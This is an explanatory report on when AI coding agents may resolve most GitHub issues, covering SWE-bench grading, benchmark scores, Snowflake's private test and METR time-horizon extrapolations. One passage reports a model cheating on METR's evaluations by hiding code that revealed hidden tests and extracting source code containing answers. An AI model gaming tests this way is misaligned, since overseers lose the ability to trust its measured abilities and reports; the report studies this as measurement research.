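# When AI systems will resolve most real GitHub issues, and the evidence behind the forecasts

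## What it means to resolve most GitHub issues

GitHub is a website where programmers store and work together on the code for software projects. Much of the work there starts from an issue, a written report of a bug to fix or a feature to add. Somebody writes a change to the code and submits it as a pull request. A maintainer, who looks after the project, then reviews the change and decides whether to merge it into the main code.

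Since 2023 researchers have used this public record to test whether language models can do the programmer's part. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave several models 2,294 real issues, and the best model resolved 1.96%. Scores have since risen enough that some researchers and companies forecast that AI systems will soon resolve most issues without human help, including issues that take a developer several days. These forecasters do not always mean the same thing by "resolve" or "most".

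### One issue, from report to merge

A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that its function kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The report consisted of a title and a few lines: the commands that trigger the crash, the line of code where it happens, and Python's error message, which meant that the function had tried to read a variable called kern before it had a value. Any fix therefore has to give kern a value before the function reads it, or stop the function from reading it.

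A maintainer merged the pull request that fixed the bug, which also added a line to the project's tests to check that kernS turns the text (2*x)/(x-1) into the matching expression. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses the case as an example of a well-posed task, since the bug report shows exactly what goes wrong and the test checks exactly that.

A coding agent can attempt the same job. It consists of a language model and a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model instructions and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs each requested tool call, adds the output to the text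 so far and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message. A run can include hundreds of tool calls, and each one adds to the text, so the harness eventually has to replace the text with a shorter version that fits into the model's context window (the most text the model can process at once).

Researchers often specify the order of work in the prompt. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) includes a prompt that requires the agent to find the relevant code, explain its planned fix, write a script that reproduces the bug, make a minimal edit, and test the result, including on edge cases. On the SymPy bug, this would go roughly as follows. The agent searches the project for kernS and opens the file. It copies the reporter's commands into a script, runs it and gets the same error. It traces the error from the failing line to the branch that leaves kern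 without a value, edits that branch, and runs the script again without a crash. It then runs the existing tests for that part of the library to check that the edit didn't break anything else, and stops. The harness saves the changes to the files as a patch.

A forecast about AI resolving issues is a forecast about a model and a harness together, because the harness affects the result, sometimes a lot. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness with a search command that returns at most 50 results, a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, and an editor that discards edits with syntax errors. On 300 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18% with these tools and 11% with an ordinary command line. Some current harnesses have gone back to the bare command line. According to *SWE-MILE* (2026), mini-SWE-agent gives the model nothing else.

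### How a merged fix becomes a graded task

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code with and without the fix, and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing or that produced installation or runtime errors. That left the 2,294 tasks of SWE-bench.

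In each task the agent gets the project's code as it stood before the fix, and the text of the issue. The benchmark holds back the reference patch, which is the human-written change that the maintainers actually merged, and it holds back the tests that came with it. Two sets of tests decide the outcome:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is in place. The new kernS check is one of these.
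- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference patch. They are there to catch a change that breaks something else.

Together these are the hidden tests. (The agent can open and run the tests already in the project, but it does not learn which of them will count.)

A task counts as resolved if and only if the agent's patch applies to the old code and all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests then pass. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved, with no partial credit. In SWE-bench, 60% of tasks have a single fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests per task check that older functions still work. Benchmarks for other programming languages have adopted this rule, and *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports results under it for Java.

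A task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, illustrates the rule. Users reported that Sphinx formatted one section of their documentation wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model that Jimenez and colleagues trained edited the correct function, but made the new behaviour apply even when the setting was off. The edit fixed the reported case but failed a hidden test that runs Sphinx with the setting off.

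The original set also contained tasks that no agent could fairly be expected to solve, because the issue was too vague or the tests required behavior it didn't describe. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and dropped a task if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks screened. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard benchmark for coding agents.

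### Four choices behind the forecast

One choice is which issues count. SWE-bench includes an issue only if a maintainer merged a fix that came with tests. This excludes issues that nobody fixed and most vague requests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 87% of the Verified tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. Most of the tasks are also short. OpenAI's developers estimated that 39% would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour. They estimated that only three of the 500 would take more than four hours, even though OpenAI had deliberately kept every long task that passed its screening.

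Those estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had engineers fix four of the issues estimated to take under 15 minutes. According to Brand and Denain, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four issues are too few to correct all the estimates, and it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code.

Success rates also vary by programming language. In *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 36% of 60 Python tasks and 15% of 60 tasks in Go, a language common in server software. The two sets contain different issues, so some of the gap may come from the Go tasks being harder. Still, a forecast based on Python results alone covers only part of GitHub.

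A forecaster also has to decide what counts as success. The loosest standard is that the hidden tests pass. Jimenez and colleagues warned that this is not enough, because code from language models was often less complete, less efficient or harder to read than code people had written. SWE-bench Verified also runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request touched, so a patch can pass and still break another part of the project. A stricter standard is that a maintainer would merge the change. The strictest is that a maintainer did merge it and nobody had to undo it later.

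Hidden tests can fail a patch that a maintainer might have accepted, so each of these standards doesn't just add to the one before. In one Django issue, the username field on a login form had lost its length limit, and the requested fix was to make the limit appear in the page's HTML again. The hidden test checked whether the limit was stored as the number 255, but many agents stored it as the text "255", which produces the same HTML. When *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) regraded 23 patches for this task with a test that checked only the HTML, the verdict changed for 22 of them.

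The definition also depends on how much human help is allowed. In a benchmark run, nobody answers the agent's questions or looks at a half-finished patch. Everyday use can involve more help. Bolin notes that a run may end with a question to the user, and Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a routine in which the agent edits, tests and hands back its work, and a person then checks it and writes the next prompt. An agent that needs three rounds of this has helped to resolve the issue but has not resolved it on its own.

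Allowing repeated attempts can also hide human work. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 15% of the Go tasks in *SWE-rebench V2* on a single attempt and 25% when one success in three attempts was enough. Outside a benchmark, there are no hidden tests to show which of the three patches is correct, so someone has to choose. If the maintainer chooses, they are doing part of the work. Even a strict benchmark run depends on people to pick the issue, set up the software so that it runs, and write the instructions. Most forecasts of resolution "without human help" assume this preparation and mean that no person steps in between the issue and the finished pull request.

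The last choice is whether "most" refers to the number of issues or to the hours of work in them, which can change the answer. Suppose a project has 100 open issues, of which 70 would take a skilled developer half an hour each, 20 would take 2.5 hours, 8 would take 8 hours and 2 would take 24 hours. Suppose also that an agent's success rate falls from 90% on the half-hour issues to 70%, 50% and 25% on the successively longer groups.

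| Developer's time per issue | Issues | Hours of work | Agent's success rate | Issues resolved | Hours resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 70 | 35 | 90% | 63 | 31.5 |
| 2.5 hours | 20 | 50 | 70% | 14 | 35 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 64 | 50% | 4 | 32 |
| 24 hours | 2 | 48 | 25% | 0.5 | 12 |
| All (invented figures) | 100 | 197 | | 81.5 | 110.5 |

The agent resolves 81.5% of the issues but completes only 56% of the work (110.5 of 197 hours). The ten longest issues account for 112 of those hours. If the agent failed on all ten, it would still resolve 77% of the issues but complete only 34% of the work, so whether it resolved "most" would depend on whether we counted issues or hours. Raising its success rate on half-hour issues from 90% to 100% would increase the share of issues resolved to 88.5%, but the share of work completed would rise only from 56% to 58%.

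Neither total shows how well the agent handles multi-day issues, those that would take a developer more than one working day. The example has two, and the agent has a one-in-four chance of resolving each. A forecast that agents will resolve most issues "including" multi-day ones could mean that they will resolve more than half of all issues combined, which this agent already does by either count. It could also mean that they will resolve more than half of the multi-day issues themselves, which this agent is far from doing.

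There are three views on the forecast. The first is that agents already resolve most ordinary issues, those a developer finishes within an hour or so, as their benchmark scores suggest. The second is that agents will resolve multi-day issues within one to three years, because the length of the tasks they can complete has been growing quickly and steadily. The third is that reliable resolution, meaning changes that maintainers merge and keep without repairs, is further off, because short, clearly written tasks with ready-made tests are a poor guide to the rest of the work.

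## The view that agents already resolve most ordinary issues

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and leads its team, is known for calling coding "solved". His full claim, in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, was that "coding is solved for the kinds of coding that I do." Cherny works on small or fairly new codebases, such as Claude Code's command-line program. He said coding is not yet solved for customers with very large and complicated codebases, such as NASA, because the model still makes mistakes there.

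According to *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, a write-up by the Paris start-up campus Station F, Cherny considers the problem essentially solved for code that resembles what models saw in training, such as projects built with the popular web tools React and TypeScript. He expected most mainstream codebases to reach that point within months, and AI to do most of software engineering by the end of the year.

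Cherny's main evidence is his own work. He told Fortune (2026) in January that "essentially all the tedious work, Claude does it". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* that by June Cherny had not written a line of code by hand in about eight months. Claude Code now looks through GitHub issues, Twitter and Slack for things to build, and on many mornings Cherny wakes up to pull requests it has already tested, with screenshots attached. Other copies of Claude review the pull requests at Anthropic, and a person still approves them.

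Cherny told Platformer that when he asked a couple of hundred people from new start-ups whether AI wrote all of their code, about half raised their hands. Spotify has made a similar claim about its best developers, according to a TechCrunch report linked in *Head of Claude Code* from Lenny's Newsletter.

These accounts are about who writes the code, which is only part of resolving an issue. An engineer who types nothing may still guide the agent through several drafts. Cherny estimates that typing code used to take up about half of his day, and that the rest went to work such as planning, debugging and talking to users. He also leads a product that Anthropic sells. One of his favourite examples is a developer who used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in six days instead of an estimated year. Lichtenberg points out that the developer had created Bun and knew it better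 than anyone else, so he was unusually well placed to catch the agent's mistakes.

### The scores from 2023 to 2026

Benchmark scores are better evidence on this point because nobody helps the agent during a run. Scores have risen quickly on all the main coding benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
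| SWE-bench Verified | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | September 2025 | GPT-5 | 23.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | eight months later | best model at the time | 80.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 57% |

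The rise from 1.96% to 33.2% overstates how much the models improved. Claude 2 wrote each patch in one go, without tools to explore the project or run its code, and was tested on the full set of tasks, including those OpenAI later removed as unfair. GPT-4o had a better harness and was tested on the set without those tasks. The tasks stay the same from August 2024, so the rise to 80.9% reflects better models and harnesses, and possibly some exposure to the answers.

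Progress on SWE-bench Verified then slowed. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting its own scores because an audit had found that some tests reject correct fixes and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. The faulty tests lower scores and the exposure to solutions raises them, so 80.9% could be too low or too high.

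OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which Scale AI built to have harder tasks that were less likely to be in training data. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its engineers took bug fixes and new features from the history of larger projects, choosing public ones whose licences make AI companies less likely to train on them. For each task, people then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements, and sometimes specified the interface, meaning the names and inputs of the functions that the tests would use. The rule for resolving a task is the same as in SWE-bench. At launch, the best models scored around 23%, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

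OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

Most of these scores come from the companies that sell the models, but the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, has checked some of them. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS ran several models in a simple harness that offers only a command line. It also hid each project's change history and blocked access to GitHub so that agents couldn't look up the real fix. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, almost the same as the 51.6% Anthropic had reported, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above Anthropic's 53.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% against OpenAI's 57.7%, but reached 54.7% in OpenAI's own harness,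 Codex. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini fell further short of its reported 54.4%, scoring 38.3% in the simple harness and 50.7% in Codex. So the companies' figures from the middle of the series are roughly right for their largest models, provided the model has a harness that suits it.

Terminal-Bench, which gives agents tasks from several fields to finish on a command line, is less directly about issues. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* ranks GPT-6 Astra first on version 2.1 with 87.4% and Claude Opus 5 first on version 3.0 with 42.7%. Version 3.0 is much harder. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 34.1% on version 3.0. The newest results are for version 4.1, where Google claims 57% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, its fast everyday model, up from 18.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came out about two months earlier. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which collects these figures,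 warns that they are the companies' own.

The same thing has happened on other new coding tests. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 56.3% on FrontierSWE v2, and Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Researchers keep writing harder tests because agents pass most of the old ones. This fits the claim that agents can resolve ordinary issues, and low scores on a new version don't count against that claim if the new tasks are harder than ordinary issues.

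### Snowflake's test on its own code

Public benchmarks don't show whether agents do as well on code that wasn't in their training data. Snowflake, a company that sells data storage and analysis software, tested this in October 2026 with SnowPR, a set of 65 pull requests that its engineers had reviewed and merged. All but three come from one codebase with 17 million lines of non-test code, mostly in Java and C++. Snowflake says none of the code is in public training data because it is private.

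Snowflake set up and graded the tasks much as SWE-bench does, but instead of a GitHub issue, each task had a description of what to build. The changes were larger than usual for a benchmark. Human-written solutions changed an average of 262 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files for SWE-bench. Snowflake expected 43 of the 65 tasks to be hard and three to be easy.

Snowflake ran seven agents, each a combination of a model and a harness, and let each one try every task three times. It reports the results in two ways:

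- Pass@1 is the share of all trials that pass. It estimates how often a single attempt succeeds.
- Pass@3 is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of its three trials.

Suppose an agent tries three tasks three times each. It solves one task every time, another once, and the last one never. It passed four of nine trials, so its pass@1 is 44%. But it solved two of the three tasks at least once, so its pass@3 is 67%.

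The best agent on SnowPR, Claude Opus 5 in one of Snowflake's own harnesses, solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three trials, a pass@3 of 95%. Its pass@1 could be anywhere from 32%, if it passed only one trial on each of those 62 tasks, to 95%, if it passed all three. Snowflake's results by task type help narrow this range. Agents passed 80% of trials on Java-only changes, which make up most of the set, and 55% on changes that span Java and C++. The 80% seems to combine strong and weak models, so Opus 5 probably did better than that on the Java tasks. The 55% is shaky because only two tasks span both languages.

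Other tests show how wide the gap can be between solving a task on the first attempt and solving it within several. The Decoder's *Snowflake CEO finds GLM-5.2 competitive with Opus 4.7* reports on 103 data tasks that Snowflake gave to both models. With three attempts per task, Opus 4.7 solved 67% and GLM-5.2 solved 66%. On first attempts, Opus solved 53.7% and GLM 47.6%. The rate can be lower still when an agent must succeed on every attempt. In Snowflake's *A Data Engineering Benchmark for AI Agents*, the strongest agent passed 73.8% of single attempts but solved only 64.1% of the tasks on all three tries.

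Pass@1 is the right measure for the claim that agents resolve issues without human help, because when an agent makes several attempts, someone has to choose among them. This is true even when each attempt is cheap. On SnowPR, for example, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.24 per trial in Snowflake's harness.

Snowflake sells a coding agent, Cortex Code, and uses SnowPR both to improve it and to compare it with rivals. The harness that solved 62 tasks is an experimental mode of Cortex Code. This conflict of interest is a good reason to be careful with Snowflake's ranking of harnesses, but it matters less for the overall success rate, since Opus 5 had about the same pass rate in Claude Code and Cursor, which compete with Cortex Code.

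How Snowflake chose the tasks matters more. In its largest search, it used simple rules to cut 13,965 changes merged in one month to 4,218. A language model then scored these, favouring changes that needed deep reasoning and rejecting those whose tests required more than a description could specify. AI agents inspected 384 of the highest-ranked changes and approved 84, and people reviewed each task built from those. Snowflake also checked that each description named any new class or method that the tests relied on. The 65 tasks are therefore harder than typical work at Snowflake because they need more reasoning, but easier because real requests are often much vaguer.

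Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) found a much lower success rate. It tested eight agents on private code licensed from real companies. The ten tasks, such as getting billing right or calculating taxes, often involved several services. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8%. That seems to be a share of all attempts, so it should be compared with the 80% of trials that agents passed on SnowPR's Java tasks, not with the 62 out of 65. Ten tasks are too few to settle much, but leaked answers can't explain the difference because both tests use private code. A more likely explanation is that the Real-SWE tasks depend on each company's own rules, which the agent has to work out for itself.

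Cherny's caveat was that coding wasn't solved for very large codebases. A few months later, Opus 5 solved nearly all of SnowPR's tasks, which come from one such codebase. Either the models improved over those months or the difficulty he had in mind lies outside well-described, testable tasks.

### The argument as premises

The case for this view comes down to three claims:

1. Most issues are small.
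2. Agents pass the hidden tests on most small issues.
3. A patch that passes the hidden tests is close enough to a resolved issue.

If the claims about hidden tests are true, they are enough to show that agents resolve most ordinary issues. The claim that most issues are small extends this conclusion to most issues on GitHub.

The main evidence that most issues are small is the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified, which put 91% of the tasks at under an hour. Those tasks may not match the unresolved issues in a typical project.

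The claim that agents pass the tests on most small issues has the strongest support. On SWE-bench Verified, 9% of the tasks would take an hour or more. Even if the model that scored 80.9% solved all of these, it would still have passed 79% of the shorter tasks.

Forecasters who expect agents to handle multi-day issues within one to three years can accept all three claims, but they disagree with this view about how much the small issues matter. In the invented backlog from the previous section, half-hour issues made up 70% of the total but only 18% of the hours of work, so an agent that could resolve only those would leave most of the work undone.

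People who think reliable resolution is further off mainly deny that passing the tests is close enough to resolving an issue. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tests whether a benchmark score of 60% means that a model can resolve 60% of real issues, using four maintainers' reviews of 296 AI-written pull requests. Some also doubt that agents pass the tests on most small issues, at least outside benchmarks, because flawed and leaked tasks distort the scores and real issues are less clearly written than benchmark tasks.

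How much these objections matter depends on how many passing patches are actually good. Say that 90% of issues are small, that agents pass the tests on 80% of those, and that they fail on everything longer. They then pass the tests on 72% of all issues. To resolve more than half of all issues, they would need about 70% of those passing patches to be good enough to merge. If only 60% were, they would resolve 43% of all issues and 48% of the small ones, and the view would be false on both counts. (This leaves out good patches that faulty tests reject, which would raise both figures.)

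## The view that multi-day issues will follow within one to three years

Most forecasts that agents will soon resolve multi-day issues are based on a measurement by METR called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In 2019 the best model's horizon was about two seconds, and by spring 2026 it was at least 16 hours.

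### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster. A computer can grade all of them. METR then works out a model's horizon in four steps:

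1. Skilled professionals attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, which stops one very slow attempt from distorting the average. For 21 of the original tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.
2. The agent attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale every doubling of length is an equal step, so seconds and hours fit on one curve.
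4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the success rate, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any β. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

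A time horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish much faster than the people METR timed. Those people averaged about five years of relevant experience but were new to the code, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would be slower than someone who already knew the project.

A 50% horizon is also an average, and success rates can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

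### The series and its doubling times

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
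| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 h | |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), which re-measured 14 models in January on a larger suite of 228 tasks. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be a little high. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post by Ajeya Cotra of METR. As of early September 2026, METR had not added a model to its chart since Mythos Preview in May.

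METR estimates the doubling time by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the best models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. The answer depends on which years the line covers:

| Doubling time | Period | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025, original suite | 3.4 times |
| 131 days | since 2023, larger suite | 7 times |
| 89 days | since 2024, larger suite | 17 times |

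Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months, which would mean an eightfold increase each year.

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR switched to a larger suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

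Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) allowed for this when they re-estimated the horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time, and then get harder at a nearly steady rate. Going from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

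The best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so any doubling time that includes those years looks shorter than it should. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it. From that model to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about twelvefold in a year, or one doubling every three to four months.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that OpenAI's time estimates for the easier issues were too short, which would exaggerate the growth. The result isn't evidence that agents improve more slowly on GitHub issues than on METR's tasks, but nearly all of the issues were short.

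### Where the measurement runs out

METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on only five of those 31. In a February progress report, METR (2026) describes the task suite as nearly saturated. Multi-day issues take about eight hours or more, so the forecasts depend on the part of the curve with the least data.

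The results there also depend on how METR fits the curve. In one test, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was better than the real one. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the model's 80% horizon, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The choice of tasks matters too. Without the publicly available ones, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes.

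Cheating has made the measurement even harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model it had run in the same harness. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, so we can't use them to tell whether the trend continued after Mythos Preview.

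### The odds on a two-day task

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how the curve translates into odds on long tasks. On METR's original suite its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These two readings are enough to recover the whole curve:

- The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so (1/4)^(1/β) = 27/289, or about 0.093.
- Taking logarithms of both sides gives 1/β = 1.71, so β is about 0.585.
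- A 16-hour task takes 960 minutes, which is 3.32 times the 50% horizon, and 3.32^0.585 is about 2.02.
- The predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + 2.02), or about 33%.

The same curve gives a success rate of 43% on an eight-hour task and 28% on a 24-hour one. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a model can complete some multi-day tasks long before it completes most of them. The gradual decline also means that Opus 4.5 reaches 80% only on tasks of under half an hour. At these rates, it would resolve about 71 of the 100 issues in the invented backlog from the first section, and about half of the hours of work.

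The 33% estimate is rough. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gives a 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Given that interval, and with the curve's slope held fixed, the success rate on a 16-hour task could be anywhere from 22% to 54%. The 80% horizon isn't an independent check, because METR fits only two numbers per model and a change at one end of the curve moves the other.

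### Counting doublings to a three-day task

For issues that agents are supposed to resolve without help, an 80% success rate is a more useful threshold than 50%. Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on METR's tasks. A task that takes three working days, or 24 hours, is 7.7 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about three times to reach it.

If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, they would reach 80% success on three-day tasks in 12 months. At 207 days per doubling, it would take about 20 months, and at 89 days, under nine months. Counting from May 2026, when METR added the model to its chart, the first two rates lead to around May 2027 and January 2028.

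*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a shortcut for this estimate, which is that agents will do with 80% success what they now do with 50% success after the time horizon doubles twice. This holds only if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, and for Opus 4.5 it was nearly 11 times as long, which is more than three doublings. Because this ratio varies so much between models, it is safer to start from a measured 80% horizon.

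Both dates assume that the doublings continue and that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. The two grew at almost the same rate in Kwa and colleagues' data, doubling every 204 and 207 days. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's lines in the same way to tasks of a day, a week, a month and a year, and calls the resulting dates an extrapolation rather than a forecast. Its error bands leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

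The dates also assume that a 24-hour issue is about as hard as a 24-hour METR task. One reason to doubt this is that length may predict difficulty less well on paid software work. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of real freelance jobs, a job's price did not correlate with whether models could do it. In its note, METR treats price as a decent stand-in for hours of work and has no explanation for the result.

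The length of an issue also depends on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a small set of METR's own pull requests and found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents did as well as METR would predict from the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. If "multi-day" means several days for a maintainer, the same issue could take a contractor 120 to 432 hours. That adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, so the wait from May 2026 becomes 21 to 29 months at the four-month pace and three to four years at the slower one.

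That is probably too pessimistic for long issues. A contractor learns a codebase only once, so the gap should narrow as the work gets longer. METR's alternative curves also suggest that its 80% horizons are too low, perhaps by as much as half, which would remove one doubling from the forecast. Still, the forecast can depend as much on whose time the forecaster counts as on which doubling time they choose.

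### Forecasts based on the trend

In the original extrapolation, from March 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected the 50% horizon to pass one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

Anthropic's forecast assumes the faster pace. If the trend holds, Anthropic expects tasks that take a skilled person days to come into range during 2026, and says tasks that take weeks could follow in 2027. It describes the trend as the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete", but the 12 hours it gives for Opus 4.6 is a 50% horizon. From there, the horizon reaches two working weeks in about 11 months. From Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, it takes about 19 months, or until the end of 2027. The forecast for 2027 is therefore possible at either success rate, though only just at 80%.

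Anthropic also has some evidence from its own staff's use of Claude Code. In May 2026, the agent succeeded in 76% of their sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if another copy of Claude judged that the agent had clearly done the task without needing corrections. These sessions are closer to real work than METR's tasks, but Anthropic's own model judged them, and engineers may tend to give the agent problems they expect it to solve.

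The forecast comes from Anthropic, which sells the models, and it is conditional. Anthropic admits that growth could flatten into an S-curve, or that shortages of chips or energy could slow it, but considers this unlikely because none of its measures has flattened yet. The forecast covers the length of task a model can handle, but not the share of issues that agents will resolve or whether maintainers would merge the results.

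The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a much more demanding milestone called an automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company in place of its human programmers. It would have to handle the hardest projects as well as typical ones, so agents could resolve most multi-day GitHub issues well before one exists.

The group's model extends METR's trend but allows each doubling to take more or less time than the last. One argument for expecting the doublings to speed up is that an AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. METR warns in its note on limitations that there is little data on how strong this effect will be. Changing only the model's setting for this effect moves its date for the first automated coder between 2028 and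 2050.

The date for three-day issues depends much less on this setting, because it is only about three doublings away. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. Ten doublings then take 26 months if each takes 10% less time than the last, 40 months if the pace is constant, and 64 months if each takes 10% more time than the last. Three doublings take 11 to 13 months in all three cases.

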